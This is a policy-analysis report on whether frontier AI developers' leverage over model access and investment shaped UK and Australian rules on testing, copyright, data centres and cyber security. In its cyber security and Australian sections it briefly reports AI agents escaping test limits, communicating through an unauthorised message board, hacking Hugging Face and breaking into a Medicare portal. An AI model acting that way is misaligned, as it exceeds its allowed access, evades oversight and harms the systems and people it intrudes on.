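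### How a developer could withdraw access

A developer could withdraw without breaking a contract or making an announcement. It could refuse access outright, but it could also give AISI a model two days before launch when AISI needed three weeks, leave the filters on, or stop explaining how the safeguards work. Only an outright refusal would be likely to reach the newspapers. The other methods would make AISI's tests much less informative, and the company could blame a busy launch schedule.

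The September episode is the best example of an outright refusal. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) traces the request to withhold models from AISI to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Kelly counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. On 11 October, 19 days after the launch, news came that the White House had changed its mind.

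None of these reports links the request to British legislation. The UK had no frontier AI law in September and ministers were not about to introduce one, so the lack of legislation did not protect AISI's access. But the episode probably made officials more nervous about losing it again. In July Narayan had told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. On 23 September he wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, still keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). By December Reynolds was arguing against a legal duty to test. The September episode may have contributed to this change, but Narayan had also begun to argue against a bill for other reasons, and he and Reynolds may have held different views.

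### Threats and anticipation

In his reported remarks, Reynolds described losing access as a possibility and did not attribute the idea to any company. The Guardian's report, as Constantin relays it, describes what officials feared and does not mention any warning they had received. This suggests that ministers and officials were anticipating how developers would react. The evidence is thin, because a developer would probably warn the government in private.

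The companies had plenty of opportunities to bargain over access to their models. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before he set out his AI policy to MPs on 30 November. In a letter to Narayan in September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah complained that Matt Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Onwurah called his plan to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, "a clear conflict of interest". His appointment gives Anthropic a good understanding of what ministers worry about, but it is not evidence that he or the company used access to models to bargain with the government.

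OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind also answered questions in public on 13 October, when they told Byrne's committee how they work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs could ask each company at a later hearing whether it would keep sharing models early if testing became compulsory. An answer on the record would be more useful than officials' guesses, and a company that promised to continue would find it awkward to stop.

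Developers can have leverage over ministers without making a threat. This leverage depends on what ministers predict developers would do, and they could be wrong. The best evidence for checking their prediction is how developers have behaved under other laws.

### How often companies delay models in the UK

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's US release date with its release dates in the EU and the UK. When a model arrived late or was never released, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

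| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay in getting the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The percentages imply about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK. That total of 67 is close to the dataset's 68, so the researchers probably counted a model twice if it was late in both places. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation. In nine others, the main cause was another factor, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready.

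Data protection law was the main regulatory cause, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video had more problems than text products. For example, Fortune (2025) complained in January that OpenAI's video generator Sora, released elsewhere in late 2024, was still unavailable in the EU and the UK, and blamed the region's regulation.

A GovAI study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any frontier AI releases. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) led with this finding. This is limited reassurance, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, after the period had ended.

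The UK had no frontier AI law during the study, so the 7% doesn't measure the effect of such a law. But it does show that companies will hold back products from Britain when they see a legal risk, which gives Reynolds's fear some basis. If ministers later passed a law and the share rose well above 7% while the EU's stayed the same, the law would be a likely cause.

The difference between the two columns is more informative, because Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet companies delayed or withheld fewer releases in Britain. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Delays also became rarer over time in both places, possibly because regulators had by then clarified the rules. This suggests that a short British law with clear tests and firm deadlines would do much less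 damage than a vague one, and that the years of uncertainty over the frontier AI bill may themselves have done harm.

The 7% figure counts a minor update as much as a major new model, so it doesn't measure how much of what British users wanted was affected. The researchers also had to infer companies' motives from public sources, and a company with an unfinished product may be happy to let people blame regulators. The study covers models on general release, so it doesn't show what would happen to AISI's early access.

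Smith, who opposes the government's new powers over AI developers in the cyber security bill, cited the 7% as evidence that "regulatory friction is already delaying British access to frontier models". That was a fair description of earlier years, but by GovAI's count no company delayed or withheld a public release in Britain in the first five months of 2026, and British users had never waited for the model ranked highest at the time.

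GovAI thought that American national security policy might now be the greater barrier to access. Companies had begun to offer some of their most sensitive models only to selected organisations. US export controls had also made Anthropic withdraw its Fable model, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of Mythos. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described a similar shift of power in July from the laboratories to the Trump administration. A British promise not to regulate would do little to prevent such a loss.

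### Byrne's reply

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, basing his argument on where companies sell their models. His own committee had noted that companies based in the United States and China build most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. But a developer that sells subscriptions to British customers is doing business in the country, and a court could fine it or order it to stop selling. OpenAI has offices and staff in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, so both would find an order hard to ignore.

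The day before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said at the Doha Forum that developers should let independent researchers examine advanced models before they go on sale. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Reynolds was declining to require by law what Metreweli wanted to become standard practice. They may disagree less than this suggests, since Metreweli could be satisfied if developers everywhere accepted outside testing without a British law.

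Her comparison with medicines supports both sides of the argument. Drug companies need a regulator's approval before selling in Britain, and they do not abandon the country because of it. But they often apply in larger markets first, so some British patients wait longer for new treatments. A testing law for AI could work in much the same way, with companies more often releasing models late in Britain than leaving the country.

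Ministers had also accepted part of Byrne's argument. In October they proposed a clause for the cyber security bill that would let officials inspect and test the systems of foreign AI developers. Smith objected that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models, which is close to what Reynolds said six weeks later. The government evidently thought the risk acceptable in that case. The two positions can be reconciled, because officials would use the cyber powers when they saw a particular problem, whereas a testing duty would apply to every new frontier model. But ministers cannot believe that every legal power over developers would cost Britain its access.

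### What a developer would lose by leaving

The UK has about 70 million people, compared with about 450 million in the EU, so a developer could survive without it, but leaving to avoid a test would still be expensive. Suppose a developer earns £300 million a year from British customers after the cost of serving them. A new law costs it £10 million a year in staff and paperwork, and delays each of its four annual releases by three weeks. The older models stay on sale during those 12 weeks, so the developer loses perhaps a tenth of its earnings from that period, or about £7 million. The law would then cost the company about £17 million a year, compared with £300 million a year for leaving.

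The result could change if British rules affected the company's business elsewhere. A developer might fear that a bad test result in London would force it to hold back a model worldwide, or that larger countries would copy the law. It would then have a reason to resist the rules that had little to do with British sales. It might also release models late in Britain to discourage other governments from copying the law.

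Meta delayed or withheld models more often in the EU than in Britain, although the EU has more than six times as many people. Companies seem to consider the legal risk of a particular product as well as the size of the market.

Developers already do business in California and the EU, which have both passed laws covering frontier models, so they are unlikely to withdraw completely from Britain over similar duties. But a British requirement for independent tests before every release might go further than either law, and the EU's rules became enforceable too recently to show how developers will respond to them.

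American policy is a better argument for Reynolds's caution than the companies' commercial interests. If British law had required AISI to test models before they went on sale, the developers could not have obeyed both governments in September 2026. They would probably have kept Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models off the British market for around three weeks, until the White House relented. Because testing was voluntary, British customers could get the models while AISI waited. Parliament could reduce the risk of such a delay by letting ministers waive a compulsory test, or by accepting results from AISI's American counterpart.

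By contrast, developers would lose little money by ending early access, though they would lose AISI's help in finding flaws and some of their credibility with governments. AISI could test a model as an ordinary customer once it was on sale, but by then the public would be using it, and AISI would probably have to work with the filters on. A law could give AISI a right to examine models before they are sold in Britain. A law that made companies volunteer information or answer testers' questions frankly would be much harder to write, and developers might become more guarded if a regulator could use AISI's findings to punish them. The officials' fear is therefore more convincing than Reynolds's broader warning.

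### Whether the 2025 agreements created this leverage

Most of this leverage would exist without the agreements. Google DeepMind had been giving AISI models to test since November 2023, more than two years before it signed its memorandum. British businesses would want the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic even if DSIT had signed nothing with either company. Meta was not on Narayan's list of companies with AI memoranda, yet it delayed or withheld releases in Britain more often than the average for the four companies in GovAI's study.

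The three developers that Narayan named in July as giving AISI early access had all signed memoranda, so the agreements may have helped to maintain that access. But AISI would want to work with these three anyway, because they are among the leading developers. The memoranda may also have given ministers more to lose, particularly because Google DeepMind promised priority access. They did not prevent the White House from interrupting AISI's arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic in September, although both companies had signed.

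## What companies asked for and what the rules became

If ministers held back because of what the companies controlled, British rules should have moved towards what the companies wanted. Many of their requests are on record in policy papers, consultation responses and evidence to Parliament, and can be compared with what happened on model testing, copyright, data centres and cyber security.

A rule that matches a company's request does not prove that the company influenced it. Ministers may already have wanted the same thing, or someone else may have persuaded them. The companies also disagree with one another, so almost any decision will please at least one of them. Refusals are more informative because they show that a company lacked the leverage to get something valuable it had openly asked for, although it may still have privately prevented something worse.

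### Model testing and incident reporting

The companies take different positions on compulsory testing. In *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, a policy paper from September 2024, Google favoured leaving AI to existing regulators. Microsoft told MPs in February 2026 that Britain had done well to pause before regulating, but the company had also drafted its own AI bill.

OpenAI's position has changed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked American senators in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told them that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Anthropic has supported more legislation than Britain has passed. In September 2025 it endorsed a Californian bill that made large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Meta has been the large developer most resistant to regulation, and in July 2025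 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. The companies addressed most of these statements to other governments, so the statements are an imperfect guide to what each company told DSIT.

In September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published letters inviting four AI companies to appear before it (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). MPs planned to ask whether testing before release should be "legally mandatory" in Britain, and whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of incidents such as deceptive behaviour by a model. A developer could accept a duty to report incidents and still oppose a test that might delay a launch. The committee did not invite Cohere, which suggests that MPs also saw it as marginal to a frontier AI law.

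All four companies sent senior policy staff on 13 October, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, formerly Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street. MPs heard first from critics of the industry, including a former OpenAI researcher (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*).

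Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in British rules. The table shows what each gap leaves to developers, with an estimate of whether the law Peter Kyle described in 2024 would have filled it. That law would have made sharing test data compulsory and given AISI a legal basis.

| Gap | Position without a law | Would Kyle's plan have filled it? |
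|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Each developer sets its own limits | Probably not |
| Legal powers of access to models | AISI needs the developer's permission | Largely |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Developers can choose whether to allow them | Partly |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | A developer can use a risky model in-house before release | No |
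| Safety evidence before release | A developer can launch without submitting any | Partly |
| Compulsory incident reporting | A developer can keep a serious incident quiet | No |
| Power to stop a release | AISI can advise but not forbid | No |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | A developer can publish a model's weights, which nobody can recall | No |
| Liability and redress | Injured people may struggle to hold a developer responsible | No |
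| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff who report dangers take a personal risk | No |

Kyle's bill would have left most of these gaps open, so its absence explains only some of the freedom developers have in Britain. The bill was narrow from the start, partly because it built on the Seoul commitments, in which companies had agreed to publish their own risk thresholds. The companies therefore influenced the bill's design by writing the commitments it would have made binding. Their influence came from expertise and early cooperation, and did not depend on data centre investment or a threat to withhold a model.

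The lack of legal duties is closest to what Google and Microsoft said they wanted. But Google was asking ministers to keep the system they already had. In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government had chosen to rely on existing regulators, and Labour inherited that approach. When Jonathan Reynolds defended sector-based oversight in December 2026, he was repeating a British policy that predated all the deals. The outcome fits Anthropic's position less well, since the company had publicly supported reporting duties for developers elsewhere and Britain still had none.

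Developers also benefit from rules they did not visibly ask for. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A small business that buys a model usually has to accept the seller's terms, and it knows much less than the seller about how the model works. The committee wanted responsibility to lie with whoever can best prevent the harm. General contract law lets developers pass on liability, so they benefit as long as ministers leave the law unchanged.

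Ministers did add one duty that affects the developers' main products. In May 2026 a minister told MPs that the government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make previously unregulated chatbots follow rules on illegal content, according to Westminster Brief. The MP who had raised the subject wanted to move from non-binding agreements to enforceable international standards. The minister replied that existing rules applied where people use AI, supplemented by AISI's work and "some voluntary requirements". Ministers were evidently more willing to regulate what a chatbot shows a user than how a company tests the model behind it.

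### The copyright exception

OpenAI and Google asked for a change to copyright law and did not get it. In Britain, a developer that copies books, articles and images to train a model needs the copyright owners' permission unless an exception applies. Since 2014 the exception for computer analysis of texts and data has covered only non-commercial research. In 2022 the Conservative government proposed extending it to commercial use, but abandoned the idea after protests from the creative industries.

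OpenAI told a House of Lords committee in late 2023 that it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material. The committee's 2024 recommendations did little to help the company. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the committee wanted ministers to settle the dispute over copyright definitively, with new legislation if necessary. It also wanted copyright owners to be able to check whether a developer had used their work, and public money to be invested in datasets that would encourage companies to use licensed material.

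Starmer's government consulted on the question in December 2024, with four options:

- leave the law as it was;
- require a licence in every case;
- let developers train on any material they could lawfully access;
- let them do so unless the owner had opted out, and make them disclose more about what they had used.

Ministers preferred the opt-out version. A month later, Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended that British rules be at least as competitive as the EU's, which already included an opt-out.

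Even this proposal did not satisfy the companies, which objected to different parts of it. OpenAI asked for a broad copyright exception in its response to the consultation, arguing that opt-outs had proved hard to operate in the EU. Google said that owners could already block the software that collects material from their websites, and that those who opted out should not automatically be entitled to payment. It also warned that excessive transparency rules would hold back AI development in Britain.

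The creative industries opposed the plan much more strongly. According to Liz Kendall's progress report to Parliament in December 2025, 88% of respondents to the online questionnaire wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and only 3% backed the government's preferred option. The figures indicate how much organised opposition ministers would face, but they do not measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part, many of them after campaigns by creators.

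In March 2026 the government published the fuller report that Parliament had demanded and said it no longer preferred the opt-out exception. It did not replace the plan with a bill. That September, Kanishka Narayan cited copyright law as a barrier to training frontier models in Britain, an argument that relied on the absence of the exception the companies had wanted.

The order of events fits poorly with the claim that the deals gave the companies influence. Ministers came closest to the companies' position in December 2024, two months before Anthropic signed the first memorandum. They moved away from it after OpenAI and Google had both signed agreements and Google had pledged £5 billion. Some journalists thought OpenAI paused Stargate UK partly because of copyright, but the pause did not secure the exception either.

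Still, the refusal matters less to the companies because they can train models in the United States and sell them in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court held in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image model which does not store copies of its training pictures is not itself an "infringing copy" under British law. Getty obtained permission to appeal. While that ruling stands, a developer that trains abroad has less need of a British copyright exception and less reason to lobby for one.

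Ministers also resisted creators' most urgent demand, that developers disclose which works they had used. Peers voted repeatedly to add this requirement to the Data (Use and Access) Bill in 2025, but the government had the Commons reject the amendments. By autumn 2026, Britain had introduced neither a new right for developers to train on creative work nor a new right for creators to find out who had used theirs. The best explanation is that two industries with good access to ministers blocked each other. The AI companies may have had some leverage, but musicians, publishers and newspapers had enough political support to offset it.

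### Planning, power and the price of electricity

The companies had much more success with their requests about data centres. In its 2024 paper, Google urged ministers to get more built. CoreWeave named planning and power among the factors in its investment decisions, and OpenAI made its return to Stargate UK partly conditional on energy costs.

Ministers have acted on all three subjects. In September 2024 Kyle classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside power stations and water supplies. Ministers later let developers of large data centres apply for planning permission to central government instead of the local council. In November 2025 they promised AI Growth Zones help including electricity discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and £14 in the North East.

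The discounts are larger in places where the grid cannot carry all the available power to customers elsewhere. When that happens, the system operator pays wind farms to switch off, and every household shares the cost. A data centre that uses the surplus locally can reduce those payments, so ministers had a reason to offer the discount unrelated to pleasing AI companies. The discount is also fairly small compared with the extra cost of running a project like Stargate UK in Britain.

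Designating a growth zone may add little to a project that already has planning permission. EuropeanPowell (2026) writes in *Zoned by the Applicants* that ten large data centres in the North East had received permission in March 2025, six months before the government created the zone, and that no others were planned. These are probably the ten buildings of the QTS campus at Cambois. On this account, the zone gave a new name and a large investment figure to a project already going ahead. The writer advised on a critical study of the policy, but the date of the planning permission is easy to check.

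Some requests concerned local opposition. A taskforce that included Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco warned ministers that Britain had about 12 months to prevent protests against data centres, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026), which relays Guardian reports. The taskforce wanted councils to keep more of the tax that data centres pay. The government has announced that councils hosting data centres in England's growth zones will keep all the additional business rates, the tax on commercial property.

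The outcome closely matches what the taskforce asked for, but the request was easy to grant. The companies pay the same tax either way, and councils get a reason to approve buildings that residents dislike. The rest of the public sector loses the share of the revenue it would otherwise have received. Councils wanted the money and ministers wanted the data centres, so the taskforce's request suited them too.

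In October 2026 ministers were considering a different proposal, a "covenant" that could cost companies money by forcing data centres to invest in the communities around them, according to Collins (2026), in *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*. Collins attributed the idea to public anger. The government had not adopted it, and its value would depend on details such as the size of the contribution and whether companies could count spending they had already planned. A voluntary covenant would mostly help companies with their public relations, while a compulsory one would put a condition on investment that ministers had spent two years trying to attract.

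Investment most plausibly gave companies leverage over data centre policy, because they can build in Norway or Texas if British electricity is too expensive, and ministers can influence the price. But Labour had promised fewer planning barriers before it took office, and Kyle changed the status of data centres five months before the first memorandum. The companies were asking an already willing government to go further and faster, so they probably affected the size and details of the help more than the decision to give it.

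### Who ministers met about data centres

The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption examined who had access to the people making this policy. Over 12 months it sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 government agencies, asking about meetings and investment figures between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers and the most senior civil servants had met 137 businesses, some several times. They had met two community groups and no environmental organisations.

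Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* reports that businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres. Ministers met the two community groups only after deciding to put growth zones in their areas. Ministers and senior officials held just one meeting with local authorities before designating their areas, and the government never held a national public consultation on the policy. The working group it set up on sustainability had no environmental groups as members and met only once in 17 months.

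The government replied that it wanted to work closely with environmental groups and communities, and that it met companies to make sure data centres benefited local areas. DSIT had gone further, saying it had consulted environmental organisations. Smoke (2026) investigated that claim for the left-wing outlet Novara Media in *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* and found no evidence for it. Officials below the top ranks may have spoken to such groups without leaving a record that either investigation found. If so, DSIT could settle the matter by naming the groups.

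The study is good evidence of unequal access. Its figures come from the government's own records, and the gap between 137 and two is too large for a few meetings missing from the count to explain. The figures may understate the companies' access, because a special adviser, Jade Leung, developed much of the policy, and special advisers face far looser rules on disclosing meetings than ministers do.

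Counts of meetings do not show what people said in them. A meeting in which a minister tells a developer to use less water counts the same as one in which the developer asks for a cheaper grid connection. A government that wants data centres has to talk to the companies that build, power and finance them, so a high number of meetings was likely under any such policy. The 137 businesses compete with one another and will not all have wanted the same thing. To show influence, Spotlight on Corruption would need to find a request made in a particular meeting, followed by a change that ministers had not already planned.

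The figures are also weak evidence about the frontier AI bill, because they concern data centres, and many of the businesses involved would have no duties under a law on frontier models. The most relevant finding is that AI companies hired 38 former ministers, senior civil servants and special advisers between July 2024 and September 2026. According to The Guardian, nine came from DSIT, including a former minister for AI and a former deputy director of international AI policy, and senior officials left government for OpenAI and Anthropic.

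A company that hires former officials learns how ministers think and which arguments work on them. The prospect of a well-paid job could also make officials more sympathetic to the industry while they are still in government. A list of appointments can't show whether this happened. That would require comparing what the officials advised before and after they began talking to their future employers. Some movement between governments and AI companies is normal, because they compete for the same small group of specialists.

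Spotlight on Corruption both investigates and criticises the policy, and it recommends a pause on new data centres until the government sets strict criteria for them. It also proposes publishing details of meetings every month, including those of special advisers. This would help ministers as well as their critics, because ministers who believe their meetings have been misrepresented could show what they discussed.

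### The cyber security amendment

Ministers proposed new cyber security powers over the same developers they had declined to regulate elsewhere. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, transport and health, and extends them to data centres. Companies that had pledged in September to build data centres would therefore face new duties for running them, including reporting serious incidents within 24 hours. Ministers had been planning the bill since 2024, and the pledges did not lead them to drop data centres from it.

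At first the bill did not deal directly with AI developers. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer said the government was legislating on cyber security across the economy but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer attributed the hesitation to fear of slowing growth and to the view that regulation had damaged innovation in Europe.

In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In her September letter to Narayan, published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

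Narayan answered part of this in his speech at Imperial College on 12 October. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, quoted him as calling frontier AI "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power". Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, listed changes to legislation and a new approach to incident response among the government's plans. Ministers tabled the amendment on 19 October.

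The clause applies to developers through their customers. The bill already covers an energy company because the public depends on it, so officials could treat the developer of a model it uses as a critical supplier. As Smith explains, they could do the same if the energy company had built its own system on a freely downloadable model, and ministers would have wide discretion over when to use their powers of inspection and testing. For the most serious breaches, the bill as introduced allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If ministers applied the same limit to an AI developer with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine would be £800 million.

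The purpose is narrower than the powers suggest. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as helping the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government also promised to limit international sharing of information under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. That may reassure developers who worry about where officials will send details of their systems.

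A developer could still release a model in Britain without showing anyone that it was safe. The clause is about cyber security, so it would not help much with a model that gives useful advice on biological weapons, or with a developer that uses a dangerous system only in its own laboratory. It could partly fill two of the ten gaps, those on access to models and incident reporting. The MPs who listed the gaps agreed their report three weeks after ministers tabled the amendment and still included both.

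The bill also gives ministers powers they may not use for some time. They plan to consult the industry and write secondary legislation, the detailed rules made under an Act. Until they do, developers will not know which of them the clause covers or what an inspection involves. The MPs' committee said in October that it would assess the bill's new protections against the evidence it heard, including on how companies test their models and report incidents (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee).

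None of the four developers with 2025 agreements appears to have campaigned publicly against the clause in the weeks after it appeared. Smith, a commentator, was more critical, mainly of the process. Ministers had tabled the clause at the last main stage for amendments, and she expected 26 October to be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. The companies may have had no time to organise or little objection, or they may be saving their arguments for the consultation. Lobbying is likely to matter most during the consultation, because the limits of the powers will depend on technical definitions that few MPs will follow closely.

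The amendment is strong evidence that the companies could not veto every rule they disliked, since ministers proposed it while still hoping for more investment. It is much weaker evidence that the companies had no leverage. After the Hugging Face attack, cyber security was the hardest area in which to resist regulation, and ministers could add a clause to an existing bill instead of finding time for a new one. Ministers also postponed the parts that would cost developers money. A frontier developer might well prefer a power that officials use after something has gone wrong to compulsory testing before release, which Reynolds rejected in December, according to Business Quarter. Ministers were willing to regulate frontier developers where the harm was visible and the powers were discretionary, but not where a rule could delay a launch.

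### Requests and outcomes

| Area | What companies asked for | Outcome by early December 2026 | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing and reporting | Google: rely on existing regulators. Microsoft: do not rush. OpenAI: no approval before release, in evidence to the US Senate. Anthropic: supported disclosure and reporting duties in California | No general legal duties on frontier developers | Ministers kept an approach they had inherited, and later feared losing access to models; the companies' earlier promises shaped the planned bill |
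| Copyright | OpenAI: a broad exception for training. Google: no automatic payment to those who opt out, and limited disclosure | No exception, and no new disclosure duty | Creators and AI companies blocked each other |
| Data centre planning and power | Google: more data centres. CoreWeave: better planning and power supply. OpenAI: lower energy costs | Simpler planning, promises of faster grid connections and modest discounts on electricity | Ministers already wanted data centres; companies' freedom to build abroad probably increased the help |
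| Data centres and local communities | A taskforce including Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco: let councils keep more tax | Councils in English growth zones to keep additional business rates; a covenant under consideration | Local opposition, which worried ministers and companies alike |
| Cyber security | No prominent public request from the four developers | Proposed powers to inspect, test and penalise developers, with the details still to come | Serious incidents, and a suitable bill already in Parliament |

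## Other governments with and without such agreements

Comparing Britain with other governments offers a rough test of whether agreements with AI companies delay regulation. If they do, governments that signed them should regulate later or more lightly than similar governments that did not. Australia and Canada signed memoranda much like Britain's, while the European Union and California passed laws covering frontier developers.

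### Australia's change of plan before signing

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed compulsory AI safeguards, or "guardrails", with a dedicated AI Act as one option. The consultation drew more than 300 responses, and companies argued that the guardrails could hinder productivity and innovation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* adds that the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended regulating only as a last resort.

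Australian ministers decided not to proceed "at this time" and published a National AI Plan in December 2025. For safety, the plan relies on existing laws and regulators but leaves open the possibility of further regulation (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Keep Australians safe*).

Australia signed its memorandum with Anthropic four months after dropping the guardrails, so the agreement is unlikely to have caused that decision. But the two are connected, because ministers used the same National AI Plan to announce that they would seek arrangements with leading AI companies, according to a briefing for the signing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026). The briefing also records that an assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, had met Anthropic in August 2025, but not what they discussed. Within days of the plan, OpenAI and the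 data-centre operator NextDC announced a A$7 billion (US$4.6 billion) project in Sydney, as TelecomTV's *OpenAI teams up down under for sovereign AI* reported.

### What the Australian memoranda contain

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), signed on 1 April, sets out plans for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute, use of Anthropic's Economic Index, and possible work with the civil service. Like the British texts, it has no legal effect. The British disclaimers deal with procurement, but the Australian one also rules out preferential treatment in "regulatory decisions". This addresses the critics' suspicion more directly than anything DSIT signed, although a disclaimer cannot show what ministers privately hoped for.

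Anthropic also accepted a condition with no British equivalent. It promised to align its Australian operations with the government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*, non-binding requirements published nine days earlier. The government had asked to discuss how the memorandum could recognise them. Emails and briefings released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that officials consulted Anthropic on them and agreed to send it a draft. Anthropic could therefore comment on the requirements before promising to meet them. The department blacked out much of the discussion, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company changed the requirements.

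The ministers' briefing listed investment as the first aim. In the Australian Government's *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (2026), the industry minister, Tim Ayres, said the agreement signalled that Australia was "open for business". Anthropic had received no government grants. On the day of the signing, Anthropic announced A$3 million in credits for Australian research institutions to use Claude, and said it was exploring investment in data centres.

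Microsoft signed an agreement three weeks later. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026) has the same wording on regulatory decisions. In the press release announcing the agreement, the Australian Government's *New agreement on AI collaboration with Microsoft*, ministers also welcomed the company's A$25 billion investment.

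### Anthropic's condition on copyright

The evidence of attempted leverage is clearer in Australia than in Britain. A Treasury briefing note, written before Dario Amodei met the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, described a proposed US$15 billion Anthropic investment as "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) cites the Australian Financial Review's report on the note, which was released under freedom of information laws. This condition was more specific than OpenAI's statement about Stargate UK, which mentioned only "regulation", and the proposed investment was several times the likely cost of the British project.

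According to the Treasury note, Anthropic wanted certainty about what it would owe copyright owners, including the many small ones who are hard to find, and did not ask for a full exemption. This request was narrower than some headlines suggested, such as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026).

Ministers had already refused an exemption in October 2025, and they did not reverse that decision after meeting Amodei. On 15 July 2026, within days of the press reports, they said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* that no company should train AI on Australian creative works "without the artist's control". Anthropic signed its first Australian data-centre lease, for a planned 2.16-gigawatt site near Brisbane, before the copyright rules were settled, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal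 For Australia AI Data Centre*. The condition may still have been genuine, because Anthropic could use the site to run models it had trained elsewhere.

The pressure may still have reached the Cabinet. David Pocock, an independent senator, alleged that ministers were considering a copyright exception in return for at least $50 billion of data-centre investment and about $350 million a year for the creative industries. The government called this inaccurate. If Pocock was right, the promise of investment led ministers to consider a concession, but they had not made one by July.

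### Australia's return to regulation

The July announcement also included a promise to legislate national AI standards in early 2027. Most of the detail concerned large data centres' use of electricity and water, but ministers said the framework would also cover AI training. On 26 August the leaders of Australia's state and territory governments backed the plan. Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026), in *Nine governments, one rulebook*, could not tell what the promised conditions on AI training would involve. A September consultation paper partly answered this by proposing safety conditions for frontier training, including incident reporting, according to Neely (2026) in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*.

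The same month, OpenAI told the government that one of its AI agents had broken into a Medicare statistics portal in June. The company had sent the warning to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

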